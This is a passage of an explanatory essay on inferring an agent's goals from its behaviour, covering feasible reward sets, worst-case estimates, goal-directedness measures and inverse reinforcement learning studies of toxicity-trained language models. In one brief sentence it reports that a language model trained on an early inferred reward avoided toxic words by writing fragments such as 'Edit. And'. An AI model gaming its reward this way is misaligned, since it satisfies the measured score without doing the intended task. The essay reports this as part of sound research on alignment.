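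These are the rewards for doing what the agent already does, the same kind that made every mistake look intentional in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions in one grid simulation, the policies based on the average reward still tended to repeat the agent's original actions. In the two rooms, a policy based on the average reward would likewise press green after someone swaps the wiring, which is right only if the agent likes the button rather than the library. Giving all policies equal weight therefore assumes a lot about what carries over to a new environment.

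In their *Robustness* paper, Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. In their example, Alice values three kinds of object along a road, and a program has to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence about her preferences, including one demonstration, the rewards that still fit give figures from −0.62 to 1.02.

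The program reports the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The value with the smallest worst-case error need not come from any reward that fits. If the only values left were −1 and 1, for instance, that value would be 0.

### Is the weakest hypothesis the same as the whole set?

At the four doors, "left at A and B, anything at C and D" permits exactly the behaviours of the four plain policies that fit the record. This single hypothesis and the set of four policies can still differ, even though the hypothesis looks like a compact way of writing down the set.

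Suppose the observer learns that the agent always turns the same way at C as at D. Two plain policies remain, left at both doors and right at both. In the vocabulary of eight facts, such as "left at C", no single statement permits only those two, so the weakest correct policy still permits all four combinations of turns. An observer who kept both plain policies can predict the turn at D after seeing the turn at C, but one who kept only the weakest correct policy can't. Adding the fact "same turn at C and D" to the vocabulary would fix this case, but keeping a list of policies doesn't require a new fact for each pattern.

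Keeping a set of hypotheses also separates what the agent accepts from what the observer doesn't know. "It wants buttons, or it wants books" describes two possible agents, and a helper can work out how much each would value each room. "Anything that gives it buttons or books is acceptable" describes one agent that is satisfied with either. A helper who confused the two descriptions might give books to an agent that wants only buttons.

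### Does the behaviour support any goal?

All of this assumes that the agent has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat that as a hypothesis too. They describe a *device* by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device, and illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid.

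Their device resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which has its behaviour built in. If any program can describe a device, that program can include a planner and a reward, so the device's description need never be much longer than the agent's. The comparison is informative only if the observer limits how devices can be described.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a proposed goal improves predictions of behaviour. For a given goal, they consider the greatest-entropy policy at every possible level of success and pick the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is

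E[ log π_goal(a | s) − log(1/k) ],

added up over decisions, where π_goal is that policy and k is the number of available actions. A score of 0 means that the goal predicts no better than random guessing.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable but scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, because it gets there only half the time.

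A high score doesn't identify the goal. The agent that presses green 80% of the time scores 0.19 per press whether we suppose it likes the button or the library. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues count always failing at a goal as highly goal-directed, though they note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding a goal from pursuing it.

When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest one found over a class of possible goals. If that class includes every way of rewarding actions in each situation, it includes log π, the log of the agent's own action probabilities, and the score measures only how far the behaviour is from random. The mouse that always goes left would then score 0.69 for the goal of going left. The measure is more useful when the possible goals concern outcomes, such as getting the cheese.

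### Inferring what language models pursue

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model learned from people's preferences scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that the learned reward function is opaque and presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to study it.

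Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from examples of toxic and non-toxic text. The reward they inferred was a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text.

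The inferred rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This is weaker evidence about the models' objectives than it seems, because the examples contrasted toxic text with non-toxic text. A method that learned to detect toxicity would do well even if the model's objective also included something else.

A new round of training with the inferred rewards reduced the smaller model's probability of toxic completions from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward. Neither reward had much effect on the larger model, where the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the inferred one.

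Sixty rounds of fitting produced 60 different rewards for the smaller model. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight of these that classified about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That makes sense for designing a new model, but it doesn't show which reward describes the existing one.

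Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead. They compared continuations of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from models before and after toxicity training, and assumed that the trained model's version was usually better. If Δφ is the difference in features between the two texts and θ is the list of weights, the probability of preferring the trained model's text is

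1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ)),

where α is fixed in advance. They started with a bell-shaped prior for each weight and updated it in five rounds. The average reward ranked pairs correctly 75% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When they repeated the test with helpfulness instead of toxicity, both figures were about 73%.

Keeping the distribution helped to spot unfamiliar inputs. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested how well different signals identified the resulting texts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58, the average reward about 0.7, and the spread of the rewards 0.86 to 0.88.

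Bou and colleagues also claim to have reduced the ambiguity between rewards. Going from one round to five lowered the logarithm of the distribution's volume from −196 to −897, while accuracy in ranking pairs stayed about the same, at 76% and 75%. But their approximation treats the weights as independent, which can make the volume shrink even when the data can't separate two rewards.

Suppose two features, such as pressing green and reaching the library, always occur together. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. In a simple version with normally distributed errors, a prior variance of 1 and 99 observations, the variance of each weight stays at about 0.5. The approximation gives 0.01 for both, so it makes the observer look certain about two weights that the data can't separate.

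More rounds did produce a more usable reward. A model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on the later rewards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the researchers knew the training reward in advance. Neither study shows that the method would find an unknown goal in a model that acts over many steps.

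### The costs of keeping the set

One drawback of keeping every hypothesis that fits is the computation it requires. Finding the worst reward in a feasible set is hard in general, and Bayesian methods usually need approximations, which can hide the ambiguity the methods are supposed to measure.

Another is that the set may be too wide to settle the question. The range from −0.62 to 1.02 doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Manski accepts that someone who keeps several hypotheses can call a choice reasonable but not optimal, and replies that a claim of optimality based on one arbitrary hypothesis would be fragile. That is a good reply when it is possible to wait or gather more evidence. Otherwise, the choice depends heavily on the decision rule instead of on a preference for simple hypotheses, and people can disagree about the rule just as they do about simplicity.

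The answer also depends on which hypotheses the observer admits. Dominitz and Manski want a list that includes all credible possibilities but not so many that it disregards what people know, though they acknowledge that "credible" has no precise definition. If the observer admitted every possible planner, every reward would fit the behaviour again. Leaving out a real possibility can be just as serious a mistake, and decision theory has no method for listing possibilities that nobody has thought of.

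Adding even one hypothesis can change the decision. Suppose the helper realises that the agent may care only about quiet, and that the three rooms, in the table's order, would then be worth 8, 2 and 3. Their greatest regrets become 7, 6 and 5. A helper that minimises its greatest regret would now choose the room with books and one button instead of the mixed room, although the room with only buttons would be much better than either for an agent that wants quiet.
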